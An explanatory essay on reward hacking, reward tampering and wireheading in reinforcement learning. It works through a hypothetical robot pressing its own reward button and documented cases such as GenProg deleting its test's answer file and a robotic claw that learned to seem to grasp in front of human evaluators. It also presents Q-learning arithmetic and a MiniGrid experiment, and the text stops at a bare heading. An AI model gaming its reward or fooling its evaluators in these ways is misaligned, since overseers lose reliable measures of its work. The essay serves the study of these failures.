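# Agents that press their own reward button: self-stimulation in machines and animals

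## What is a reward button, and when is an agent exploiting it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a number called the reward signal. The learning rule makes actions that led to high numbers more likely. Engineers train game players, robots and language models this way. The reward signal stands in for the intended task, which is what the designer wants the program to do. The signal can come from a game's score counter, a piece of software or a person with a switch. The simplest source is a reward button, a physical or software switch that delivers reward whenever anyone or anything presses it. A program that can reach the button may learn to press it instead of doing the intended task.

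In a hypothetical example, a trainer wants a robot to fetch blocks and rewards it by pressing a button on its head each time it brings one. One day the robot rolls under a low shelf, and the shelf's edge presses the button, giving the robot the same reward as for a block. A week later, the robot spends most of its time at the shelf.

### What the robot learns from

At each step the robot is in some *state*: where it stands, where the block lies, how its gripper is set. It takes an *action*, such as turning left or closing the gripper. The world moves to a new state and a reward arrives, here 1 if the button went down and 0 if it did not. The robot's *policy* is the learned rule that picks an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor γ between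 0 and 1, the return from step t is

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The return depends only on reward, so the robot can do better by bumping the shelf than by fetching blocks. As an invented example, suppose γ is 0.9 and each fetch takes ten steps, with the trainer pressing the button on the tenth. A robot that fetches block after block has a return of about 0.6. A robot that keeps its head against the shelf collects 1 on every step, so its return is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Even if it first bumps the shelf on the tenth step, its return is about 3.9.

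A learner also needs *exploration*, which means sometimes trying an action other than the one it currently rates best. Without exploration it would never learn that fetching earns a reward, but exploration can also lead it under the shelf.

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's main textbook, treats the computation of reward as part of the agent's environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this the secure feedback assumption. They think it holds for many present systems, because a simulator keeps the reward separate from the simulated world and a robotics laboratory often keeps the robot away from the computers that calculate its reward. There is no such separation when the reward button is on the robot's own head.

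### From the block to the number

When the robot brings a block, the trainer sees it and judges that it counts. The button goes down, a sensor under the button fires, a number reaches the learning program, and the program updates the policy. The reward channel is everything between the block's arrival and the number reaching the program. An agent can get reward it was not meant to have at almost any point in this channel.

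An agent rewarded for fetching a block can push the block away and fetch it again all day. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of how learning systems might go wrong by accident, describes a similar case in which an imagined office robot earns reward for cleaning up messes and therefore makes more of them. Much of the later vocabulary for such failures goes back to this paper.

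An agent can also influence what its trainer sees. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes from AI researchers, recounts a 2017 experiment in which people watched clips of a robotic claw and judged which clip came closer to grasping an object. They saw the scene from one camera angle, and the claw learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

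The trainer's judgement is harder to manipulate physically than a button, but a machine that can talk might be able to influence it. Kumar and colleagues imagine a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction and steers the user towards addictive games, because a user with predictable tastes is easier to please. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues that an agent whose reward comes through a human has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

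Kumar and colleagues studied the reward button in a simulated world. Their agent moves around a 3D room collecting apples, and its reward is stored as the distance between two blocks in the same room. Pushing one block corrupts the reward briefly, while pushing the other corrupts it permanently. An agent trained on that distance went straight for the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples.

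An agent could also interfere with whatever does the measuring, for example by shorting a sensor's contacts. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination and stops driving. Beyond the sensor, an agent could target the code that computes the reward or the machine register that holds it, according to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for learning reward functions from people. Its example is Super Mario World, where certain sequences of moves make the console run arbitrary code, so a player could in theory give itself a higher score. The agenda calls existing examples of this sort somewhat contrived.

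That leaves the policy update. An agent with access to its own learning code could change how a reward affects it. The robot with the button has no such access, but it doesn't need it, because the update uses only the reward's value. A 1 has the same effect whether it comes from the trainer's thumb or the shelf.

### Gaming, hacking, tampering, wireheading

Researchers have four names for this family of behaviour and do not agree on how the names fit together.

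*Specification gaming* has the most settled meaning. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it, although the sensors worked and the code ran as written.

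Some writers use *reward hacking* to mean the same thing. Dharna and colleagues do, and they sort the cases by what needs repair, either a flawed reward signal or an environment that leaves open a route the designers never meant to allow. They call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* instead uses reward hacking as an umbrella term for reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a mistake in what the reward function rewards, and *reward tampering*, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward.

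Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward tampering. They write the reward the designer intends as R(S_t; Θ*) and the reward the agent observes as R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state of the world and Θ is the settings of the reward function. In the first kind, the agent tampers with the function itself, which changes Θ_t. In their toy example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. The designer wants only diamonds, but some floor tiles change the reward settings when the agent steps on them. The best policy for a standard learner is to set the reward for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collect both. In the second kind, the agent tampers with the function's input. The settings stay the same, but the agent adds fake diamonds to the input, like pictures taped to a camera lens.

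The definitions behind these examples depend on what the designer expected. An agent tampers with the reward function when it influences the function by breaking a condition under which the user expected it to match the intended one. An agent tampers with the function's input when it changes the relation between the world and the observation beyond the intended range. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, but this isn't tampering because the designer allowed for it.

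Sources differ on whether reward tampering counts as gaming. Everitt and colleagues say that it excludes gaming. Krakovna and colleagues list reward tampering among the challenges to overcome in solving specification gaming, and *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), a paper on language models, calls it "an advanced form of specification gaming". Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar co-wrote the first two papers, so this looks more like loose usage than a dispute. Everitt and colleagues are not quite consistent either, because later in their paper they describe input tampering, in which false input fools a working reward function, as "a specific variety of gaming". The exclusion seems to hold only for cases where the agent leaves the whole reward process alone, as the Lego arm did.

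*Wireheading* is the most loosely used of the four terms. The word recalls experiments on rats with electrodes in their brains. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey that restates the scheme of Everitt and colleagues, uses it only for rewriting the reward function's source code, and lists influencing the users who train the function, or manipulating its inputs, separately. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, applies it to any direct control of the "reward signal and/or sensors". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treats wireheading as one of several ways reward hacking can arise, in which an agent tampers with the physical thing that computes its reward.

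Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, also define wireheading as the subset of reward hacking in which the agent manipulates the measurement. They cite the hovering claw as ordinary reward hacking. But it looks like input tampering by Everitt and colleagues' definition, since the claw changed how the scene related to the picture.

The labels matter when choosing a fix. Africa and Ting argue that a misspecified reward needs a better specification, while wireheading needs a design in which the agent does not control its reward signal. For example, rewriting the rule for what counts as a fetched block would not solve the problem with the shelf.

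### Which of these the robot is doing

Whether the robot is exploiting the button depends on what the button was for. If the designer's specification was "reward whenever the button goes down", the robot meets it exactly, and the mistake lies in the specification. If a press was meant to report the trainer's judgement, a press by the shelf is a false report.

| Source | The specification was "reward whenever the button goes down" | A press was meant to report the trainer's judgement |
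|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and colleagues | Specification gaming | Specification gaming, by way of reward tampering |
| *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* | Reward hacking: reward gaming | Reward hacking: reward tampering |
| Everitt and colleagues | Gaming, so not reward tampering | Reward tampering |
| Dharna and colleagues | Reward hacking through a flawed reward signal | Reward hacking through an under-constrained environment |
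| Africa and Ting | Reward hacking | Wireheading, a kind of reward hacking |
| *AIXIjs* | Wireheading | Wireheading |

The right-hand column better fits the robot as described. The trainer installed the button for their own use and would be annoyed to find the shelf pressing it. Nobody wrote this condition down, but Everitt and colleagues also count conditions that the user assumes only implicitly.

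Even then, the kind of tampering depends on what counts as the reward function. If it is the trainer, the shelf fakes the function's output, which Everitt and colleagues class as tampering with the function. If it is the line of code that turns "button down" into 1, the button is the function's sensor, and the shelf feeds false input to intact code. Everitt and colleagues accept this kind of dependence. A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards, does not mark any part of the world as the reward function, so it cannot represent tampering with that function until someone adds the label.

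The formal test that Africa and Ting propose has the same problem. They call an action task-focused if it affects the observation that determines the reward only by changing the state of the world, and they say an agent is wireheading if it chooses an action that affects the observation in any other way. Bumping the shelf is therefore wireheading if the state leaves out the button's position, but if the state includes it, the bump is just another change to the world, which the sensor reports correctly.

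A robot can cause its reward button to be pressed without exploiting it. For example, a robot that fetches blocks because this gets its trainer to press the button is working as designed. In the essay *Reward button alignment*, Steven Byrnes considers a machine whose reward function is wired to a button on a wall. He argues that wanting a person to press that button is no more a wireheading motive than wanting to eat when hungry.

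The first bump is also hard to count as exploitation, because it may have been a random exploratory move. Kumar and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback mechanism in working order. They measure the gap between the value written to the reward store and the value the agent reads, along with performance on the real task, and use another agent design as a baseline. The robot's trainer could do something similar by counting button presses. If the trainer pressed the button 40 times in a day and the sensor fired 300 times, something else triggered the other 260 rewards. If the robot bumps the shelf about as often as an untrained one and still brings blocks, the button is badly placed. If it bumps the shelf more often each week and stops bringing blocks, it has learned to exploit the button, whether or not it knows what a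 button is.

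## Which machines have been seen triggering their own reward?

The robot that bumps its head on a shelf is hypothetical, so it illustrates a mechanism but is not evidence that the mechanism occurs. No first-hand account has come to light, from a robotics laboratory or a hobbyist, of a real robot that learned to press a reward button on its own head. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind keep a public list of specification gaming cases, which had around 60 entries by 2020. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list stored in April 2024, has entries for a Roomba and a football-playing robot but none for a robot with a button on its head. *Goal Misgeneralisation*, a fuller copy that includes cases from 2023, has no such entry either. The live list may have gained one since.

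There are documented cases of machines triggering their own reward. Most of these machines are programs, and several of the cases only look like button-pressing.

### A praise button on a robot dog

Sony's robot dog AIBO had a reward button, a sensor on its head that owners pressed to train it. According to a manual page, *Using the head sensor of AIBO*, a gentle press towards the back praises the robot, which then does more of whatever it is doing. A press towards the front scolds it, and it does less. Owners could also praise it by saying "Good boy" and scold it by saying "Don't do it". *From you to AIBO*, from another of the manuals, maps the ten touch sensors on the ERS-220 model and labels only the head sensor "Praising/Scolding". *Learning and acquiring skills*, in the manual for the ERS-7 model, gives the example of a robot that becomes skilled with a pink ball if its owner praises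 it for kicking the ball well, but may lose interest if it gets no praise.

AIBO was a commercial robot with a praise sensor that furniture could in principle press. If it walked forward under a low shelf, the edge would push the sensor towards its back, the direction for praise. Backing out would push the sensor the other way. Nobody seems to have reported an AIBO that learned to press its sensor this way, and it is unclear whether one could have. The manuals, written for owners, describe a dog that practises hard to please but give no learning rule. A press may have worked differently from the reward signal of a reinforcement learner.

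Some researchers who trained robots by reinforcement learning had a person operate the reward controls. Ullerstam and Mizukawa (2004), in *Teaching robots behavior patterns by using reinforcement learning*, also trained an AIBO, but their trainer used a remote control. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, a person signalled approval or disapproval to a robot called Nexi while it moved, and software turned those signals into numbers that Nexi learned from. Nexi could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still, and it chose among these actions based on the position of an object that the trainer moved around. None of the four actions would let Nexi send itself an approval signal.

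Early robots also learned rather little. Touretzky and Saksida (1997) observed in *Operant conditioning in Skinnerbots* that animals learn much more complicated behaviour through conditioning than robots then learned through reinforcement learning. They built a computer model of conditioning to narrow this gap and used it to train a research robot. A robot that learns only a few simple behaviours, in a laboratory where its trainer controls the reward, has few chances to discover how to trigger that reward itself.

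### A heuristic that took the credit

The oldest documented case comes from Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote to discover new concepts and heuristics, which are rules of thumb for making further discoveries. Eurisko gave each item a number called "worth", and a heuristic gained worth from the valuable discoveries that carried its name. In 1983 Lenat described a heuristic whose worth climbed almost to the top of the scale, although he could not at first see what was so good about it. The heuristic searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest worth and inserted "its name as the author", as *Goal Misgeneralisation* puts it.

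Any learning system has to determine which of its earlier actions or rules deserve credit for a success. The heuristic exploited this step and was credited with discoveries it hadn't made, as if the fetching robot were credited with a block that another robot had brought. The discoveries themselves were real, and their worth was recorded correctly.

GenProg repairs faulty software through a kind of artificial evolution. It generates many altered versions of a program, tests them and builds on those that score best. In one task, the test compared the program's output with the correct output, which was stored in a separate text file. GenProg produced a version that deleted this file and printed nothing. The version passed, presumably because the comparison found no difference between an empty output and a missing file.

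Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's developers, reported the deletion of the reference file in 2013, along with a milder case. In the milder case, GenProg had to repair a sorting program, and the test checked only whether the output was in sorted order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which counts as sorted. This is specification gaming, because the test worked as written but checked too little. Deleting the reference file, however, changed the test, which counts as tampering with the reward function under the definitions of Everitt and colleagues.

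In both the Eurisko case and the deleted file case, the winning rule or program got a high score through its own action, without the achievement that the score was meant to mark. Both are therefore self-stimulation in the full sense. Each system generated many candidates, and its scoring rule favoured one that had corrupted its own score. The fetching robot would instead get there by stumbling on a reward and repeating whatever came before it.

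### Switches, sensors and score counters

A network that played video pinball for points looks much more like an animal at a lever. Lapuschkin and colleagues described it in a 2019 paper on what neural networks really learn. By their account, quoted in *Specification Gaming Examples*, the network first brought the ball close to a high-scoring switch without using the flippers. It then nudged the virtual table, never hard enough to set off the tilt penalty, so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely. The researchers used heat maps to see which parts of the screen drove the network's choices.

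The reward channel worked correctly here, despite the resemblance. The ball did cross the switch, the game awards points for that, and nudging was a legal move. The designers had assumed that a high score would require skill with the flippers, but the network found a way to score without it. The reward channel also worked correctly for a football-playing robot whose designers gave it extra reward for touching the ball. The robot learned to get to the ball and vibrate against it, making real touches as fast as possible.

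An agent that played the arcade game Q*bert is harder to classify. Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported in 2018 that it had discovered a bug in which the game failed to advance to the second round, the platforms started to blink, and the agent quickly gained close to a million points. The researchers could not explain why. If the fault lay in the score counter, the agent had found a way to make the counter run by itself, which would be self-stimulation. If the game was awarding points for something its rules reward, the case belongs with the pinball player. The paper also describes a less extreme example from Q*bert, in which an agent lured an opponent off a cliff, earned enough points for an extra life and repeated this forever.

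In 2019, Tom Le Paine and colleagues at DeepMind described R2D3, an agent that learns partly from human demonstrations. One of its simulated tasks involved a sensor on a wall. The human demonstrators stacked two blocks so that one stayed in contact with the sensor. R2D3 instead exploited a bug. It pressed an object, which the paper calls the key, against the sensor in a precise way, and the sensor stayed active after the key had moved away.

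R2D3 used a false sensor signal to get past an obstacle, then collected a real apple. The false signal resembles the case of the shelf and the button, but here the sensor did not deliver the reward. In this group of tasks, the agent is rewarded for reaching a large apple, and the objects and devices only control access to it. Similarly, a robot that wedged open a door with a broken lock to fetch the block from the next room might annoy its trainer, but it would still have done its task.

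The Roomba is a physical machine, and the source for it is a hobbyist's own post. A Twitter user called Custard Smingleigh connected a neural network to the robot vacuum cleaner to teach it to get around without bumping into things, using a reward scheme that encouraged speed and discouraged hitting the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards, "because there are no bumpers on the back". Its collisions happened without triggering the sensor, whereas in the shelf problem the sensor fires although no block has arrived. The Roomba therefore avoided a penalty but did not deliver itself any reward.

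### When the judge gets it wrong

In a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, a robotic claw hovered between the camera and an object, which looked to viewers like grasping. A second program, the reward model, learned from the viewers' choices to predict which clips they would prefer, and its predictions served as the claw's reward. Each time a viewer mistook hovering for grasping, the reward model learned that hovering was good, and it kept rewarding the claw for hovering when nobody was watching.

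DeepMind describes the agent as having "learned to fool the human evaluator", and *Specification Gaming Examples* describes the hand as pretending to grasp. Both descriptions suggest an intention that the training does not require. Evaluators more often preferred clips in which the hand happened to cover the object, so the agent learned to produce more of them, which it could do without any concept of a viewer.

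A robot arm did something similar when its reward came from a software classifier, in a case Singh described in 2019 on the Berkeley AI research blog. The arm was learning to push a green object onto a red marker. To avoid writing a reward function by hand, the researchers trained a classifier on images of the finished task and of failures, and used its estimated probability of success as the reward. The arm found an unusual way of moving that made the classifier report a probability of 1.0 while the object was still off the marker. The training images had included no failure that looked like this one.

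Reward models for Atari games have failed in the same way. One agent kept shooting just wide of a spider because its reward model rewarded shots that looked like hits. Another, which had to catch suspects in the detective game *Private Eye*, looked left and right over and over. A Pong player bounced the ball back and forth without scoring. In each case, the reward model received accurate information from the screen but computed the wrong reward from it.

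More data can help with this kind of error. DeepMind notes that additional feedback can correct a reward model that an agent has started to exploit. Similarly, researchers could add pictures of the arm's odd pose to the classifier's examples of failure. But more data would not stop a program from deleting the file of correct answers.

Whether these agents stimulated themselves depends on how much the judge matters. The claw's reward came from people judging a picture, so it influenced an evaluator rather than pressing a button. The goal classifier rewarded the arm's pose without human judgment, and the arm could take that pose at any time, which is close to having a button. Still, the classifier was evaluating the arm, though poorly, and a better one would have withheld the reward.

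The table sorts the cases by which part of the reward channel the agent exploited. One case is Kumar and colleagues' simulated apple collector, which pushed around the blocks that stored its reward.

| Case | What the agent exploited | Self-stimulation? | Where the account comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple collector | The stored reward value | Yes | Published experiment, built to make tampering possible |
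| Eurisko's heuristic | The record of who made a discovery | Yes, though by search | The program's author |
| GenProg's deleted file | The standard for comparison | Yes, though by search | One of the program's developers |
| Q*bert bug | Possibly the score counter | Unclear | Published paper, cause unknown |
| Goal classifier | A learned judge | Borderline | Research group's blog |
| Robotic claw | A person's view of the scene | No | Published paper |
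| R2D3 | A sensor on the way to the reward | No | Published paper |
| Roomba | A gap in the sensors' coverage | No | Hobbyist's post |
| Pinball player | Nothing broken: a loophole in the scoring | No | Published paper |
| Football robot | Nothing broken: a loophole in the scoring | No | Published paper, citing other researchers |

None of the clear cases is a physical robot. The best experimental evidence, from the apple collector, comes from a world that researchers designed so that an agent could reach its reward. It shows what a learner does with that access, not how often real systems offer it. We can't estimate a rate from the list either, because it includes only failures that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting. Many were easy to see, and a person watching the Roomba or the pinball table could tell that something was wrong. Africa and Ting contrast the visible wireheading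 attempts of agents in simple grid worlds with what language models learn, which is hard to see.

### How a story outgrows its source

The entries on the DeepMind list have very different kinds of sources. The researchers themselves described R2D3 and the pinball player. The football robot comes from a 1999 paper on reward design by Ng and colleagues, who were reporting the experience of two other researchers. The source for a program that inferred image labels from the images' locations on a hard drive is a comment on the website Hacker News, under an article about how Microsoft ranked its employees.

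Details also change as people copy the entries. Lenat's story is about one heuristic among many inside Eurisko. *Goal Misgeneralisation* attributes the false signature to the Eurisko algorithm as a whole, and *Specification Gaming Examples* attributes it to a "game-playing agent" that accrues points. Eurisko did play in a game competition, Trillion Credit Squadron, which it won two years in a row with fleets that exploited loopholes in the rules. That episode has a separate entry, and people have probably confused the two. Both copies cite a 1984 article by Johnson for the authorship story instead of Lenat's own account.

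Another entry now describes a different behaviour. In *Specification Gaming Examples*, a developer of an evolution game had to remove a survival strategy in which creatures gained energy by suffocating themselves. *Goal Misgeneralisation* keeps the entry's title and the developer's name but describes creatures that mate in order to eat their young, a behaviour from a separate 1994 simulation. These are small errors in a useful resource, and readers can check them because the entries name their sources.

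The best-studied unsourced story in AI is about a neural network trained to spot tanks in photographs. In the usual version, the network works perfectly in the laboratory but fails in the field. The researchers then discover that they had photographed the tanks in one kind of weather and the empty landscape in another, so the network had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected versions going back to 1992 and two related anecdotes from the 1960s, and concluded that the event as people usually tell it never happened.

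The versions contradict one another on nearly every detail. In some, the network distinguishes tanks from bare forest; in others, American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood cutouts. The network usually relies on the weather to tell the photographs apart. In the version that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told in 2011, it relies on a difference in how a laboratory had developed two rolls of film. In a beginner's guide from 2012, it relies on the angle of the shadows, because the army had used the range in the morning and the photographer had returned after lunch. A textbook on computer organisation presented the story as a real military project in 2003 and did so again in a 2014 edition. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave exact numbers of photographs in a 2008 version, but also admitted he had never found an original source.

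Branwen and several others searched for that source for more than five years. The probable origin is a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about whether some early neural-network research might have this flaw. The research then became classified, and nobody followed up. Over time, people seem to have begun retelling the question as something that had happened. Branwen adds that the researchers had assembled their data in a way that avoided the problem.

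Retellings can distort even a well-documented experiment. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies or other dogs by the snow in the picture, to test whether people would notice the flaw. By the following year, although the paper was public, a writer was presenting the classifier as a network that had gone wrong by accident.

The story of the robot with the button on its head would spread as easily as the tank story. It is short and funny, it needs no technical background, and its mechanism is sound, so listeners have little reason to ask who built the robot. A usable first-hand report would have to describe what the machine could do, how pressing the button affected its learning, and whether it pressed more often as training went on. Branwen recommends replacing the tank story with real examples of biased data. Eurisko, whose author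 and date are known, can serve as a real example of a machine that credited itself with success.

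## How does a learning agent come to press its own button?

A robot can learn to press its own reward button without knowing that it has one. If it bumps a shelf and accidentally presses the button even once, its ordinary learning rule makes it bump the shelf more often. The more often it does so, the less it tries anything else. This doesn't require foresight, although an agent with foresight might find the button sooner.

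To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the button now gives a reward of 1 each time it goes down, and the robot has to back away from the shelf before it can press again. A bump then takes two steps, one back and one forward. Fetching a block still takes ten steps, and the trainer presses the button on the last one, for a reward of 1. The robot has four actions (forward, back, turn and grip), and the discount factor γ is still 0.9.

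### From one bump to a habit

At first the robot has no reason to prefer any action, so it picks at random. If only one ten-step sequence fetches the block, a random try has a 1/4¹⁰ chance of success, or about one in a million. A random pair of actions produces the bump once in 16 tries. At one action per second, the robot would need, on average, about half a minute of random actions at the shelf to produce the bump and about four months of random actions near the block to fetch it. Real tasks are easier, because there is usually more than one way to fetch a block and a trainer can reward half-finished attempts. Still, the robot will usually find a reward two actions away long before it finds one ten actions away.

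Once a reward arrives, the learning rule has to work out which actions to strengthen, a problem known as credit assignment. Q-learning, a standard method from 1989, keeps a number Q(S, A) for every state S and action A. This number estimates the return the robot will get if it takes action A in state S and chooses well from then on. After each step the robot updates the estimate for the action it has just taken:

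Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γ max_a Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

Here R is the reward the robot just received, S′ is the new state, and max_a Q(S′, a) is the highest estimate among the actions available there. The bracket compares the robot's old prediction with R plus its next prediction. Learning from this gap is called temporal-difference learning. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves.

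Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The robot is one step clear of the shelf, happens to roll forward, and the button goes down. Its estimate for "forward" in that position becomes

0 + 0.5[1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = 0.5

The other three actions still have estimates of 0, so the next time the robot is in that position it will roll forward unless it is exploring. Backing away from the shelf earns no reward, but it takes the robot to a position where the best estimate is now 0.5. The next time the robot backs away, its estimate for doing so rises to 0.5[0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0], or 0.225, so the move that set up the press now gets some of the credit for it. Another bump raises the estimate for rolling forward to about 0.85. If the robot keeps going, the estimates settle at about 5.26 for rolling forward and 4.74 for backing away.

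Since the update ignores where a reward came from, a robot that understood exactly what its button was for would compute the same 0.5.

The habit also limits exploration. In a common scheme, the robot takes the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random action on, for example, a tenth of its steps. It then takes each of the other three actions on 2.5% of steps. In the worst case, the robot has learned to head for the shelf from everywhere along the route to the block, so it must pick all ten steps of a fetch at random. The probability of a fetch is then 0.025¹⁰, or about one in 10¹⁶, so in practice the robot will never learn what fetching is worth.

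Exploring more would not save the task in this example, because bumping really does have the higher return. A robot that starts against the shelf and bumps it forever has a return of

0.9 / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 4.74

Endless fetching still returns about 0.6, or more precisely

0.9⁹ / (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.59

In each case the numerator is the first reward, discounted for the steps before it arrives, and the denominator accounts for the repeated rewards. Under standard conditions, Q-learning finds the best policy if the robot keeps trying every action in every state. A robot that explored this thoroughly would discover fetching and then go back to the shelf.

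### Charging for each press

The robot stays at the shelf both because it finds the bump first and because the bump pays more. A price on pressing can remove the second reason without removing the first. If each bump costs the robot c, it earns 1 − c, and fetching has the higher return when

0.9(1 − c) / (1 − 0.9²) < 0.9⁹ / (1 − 0.9¹⁰)

This works out to c > 0.87. The penalty has to cancel most of the reward because the robot can bump the shelf five times in the time it takes to fetch one block, and the first bump is also rewarded sooner. The threshold is slightly lower for a more patient robot. As γ approaches 1, delay stops mattering and only the rate of reward counts. Fetching earns one reward every ten steps and bumping earns one every two, so the threshold approaches 0.8.

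Above that threshold the best policy is to fetch, but a learner may not learn it. With a penalty of 0.9 per bump, each bump earns a net 0.1 and endless bumping returns about 0.47, which is less than the 0.59 from fetching. But a robot that has never fetched a block has no estimate of what fetching returns. It rates its other actions at 0, so it prefers to bump. Bumping becomes worse than standing still only when the penalty is above 1.

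The penalty is also hard to apply in practice, because it should cover the shelf's presses but not the trainer's, and the button registers both in the same way. Penalising tampering is easier when it is a distinct action that the designer can recognise.

### A button that is not worth staying at

Pressing the button gives the robot more reward than doing its task, so even a perfect learner would press it. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) built a case in which a perfect learner would still do the task, and found that a standard learning algorithm failed anyway.

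The experiments used two puzzles from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. In DoorKey, an agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal square. In KeyCorridor, it picks up a key, unlocks a door and picks up a ball. The agent sees only a seven-by-seven patch of squares. It earns a reward between 0.1 and 1 for solving the puzzle, depending on its speed, and nothing for failing.

Because this reward is rare, Metoyer added an *intrinsic reward*, which is one that the agent generates itself. Designers use intrinsic rewards to encourage exploration or mark progress towards a distant goal. Metoyer's version works like hunger. The agent has three needs, which are to see something new, to grasp an object and to open a door. Each need starts an episode at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount per step, up to a maximum of 1. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while grasping an object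 or opening a door brings the matching need down to 0. The agent's drive, D, is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and its intrinsic reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

r_t = D_t − D_{t+1}

When the drive rises, this reward is negative.

MiniGrid gives the agent seven actions. One of them, "done", normally does nothing in these puzzles, but in the tampering runs Metoyer made it reset all three needs to 0. In Everitt and colleagues' scheme, this is tampering with the reward function's input, which here is the state of the needs.

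The drive starts at 3 × 0.5², or 0.75, so an immediate press of "done" earns a reward of 0.75. Later presses earn much less. If each need grows by 1/160 per step, then ten steps after a press each need has reached 0.0625, and the drive is about 0.012. The agent has already lost that 0.012 in small negative rewards as its needs grew, so another press only cancels the loss.

Metoyer's proof generalises this. Without discounting, the intrinsic rewards over an episode of T steps add up to

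(D_0 − D_1) + (D_1 − D_2) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D_0 − D_T

Each middle term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel, and mathematicians say that the sum telescopes. The drive is never negative, so the total cannot exceed D_0, which is 0.75. With discounting, the return is

D_0 − (1 − γ)(D_1 + γD_2 + … + γ^{T−2}D_{T−1}) − γ^{T−1}D_T

Every term after D_0 is subtracted, and none of those terms is negative, so the total still can't exceed D_0. Pressing "done" sets the next drive to 0, which is an allowed value, so tampering can't raise the total above D_0 either.

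An episode in which the agent fails to solve the puzzle therefore returns at most 0.75. If a solution returns more than that, the best policy solves the puzzle. But the needs grow while the agent walks to the goal, and if they grow fast, the walk could reduce the return by more than the solution adds. Metoyer therefore searched 200 layouts of each puzzle for solutions and calculated their returns. At every growth rate used in training, at least one solution in each layout returned more than 0.75. In the settings with a working reset, the best solutions found returned at least 1.46 and included one or two presses of "done".

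So the best policy is to tamper briefly and then do the task. The robot with the shelf faces the opposite situation, as do the agents that Africa and Ting analyze. Africa and Ting derive conditions under which controlling the reward channel is strictly better than doing the task.

### What the agents learned

Metoyer trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that directly adjusts the probability of each action, raising it if the action led to more reward than expected. In some runs, PPO also normalised the differences between actual and expected reward by rescaling them within each small batch of experience. Each run lasted two million steps and counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end.

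| Puzzle | Growth of needs per step | Normalised? | Runs solved with the reset | Runs solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Across the four DoorKey settings, agents with the reset solved 2 of 80 runs, and agents without it solved 71 of 80.

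The resettable needs were also worse than no needs. In DoorKey with normalisation, agents that had only the task reward solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding needs they could not reset raised this to 20 of 20 at the slower growth rate, and making the needs resettable cut it to 1 of 20. In KeyCorridor, agents with only the task reward solved the task in every run.

Metoyer replayed the trained DoorKey agents on the 200 layouts. Their average return, counting both kinds of reward, was about 0.7, less than half of the 1.46 available. PPO had therefore failed to maximise the reward it was trained on. The agents did not solve the puzzle, although solving it would have completed the intended task and earned them more reward.

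Some researchers recommend bounded rewards, arguing that an agent gains little by exploiting them. Metoyer's proof supports this claim for the best policy, but the experiments show that training may not find that policy. The agents' narrow view does not explain the failure, because agents without the reset had the same view and usually solved the puzzle. A tampering agent could have done the same by never pressing "done".

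The trained agents did not press "done" obsessively. At the slower growth rate, they pressed it on only 6% of steps with normalisation and 10% without, compared with about 14% for an agent choosing at random among the seven actions. At the faster rate, they pressed it on 27% and 19%. Their other choices stayed close to random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17% of them, and they usually wandered until time ran out. Metoyer concludes that it is safer to say PPO failed to learn the task than that it learned to tamper. That seems right, although the paper's subtitle calls the behaviour wireheading.

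### Why the task was never learned

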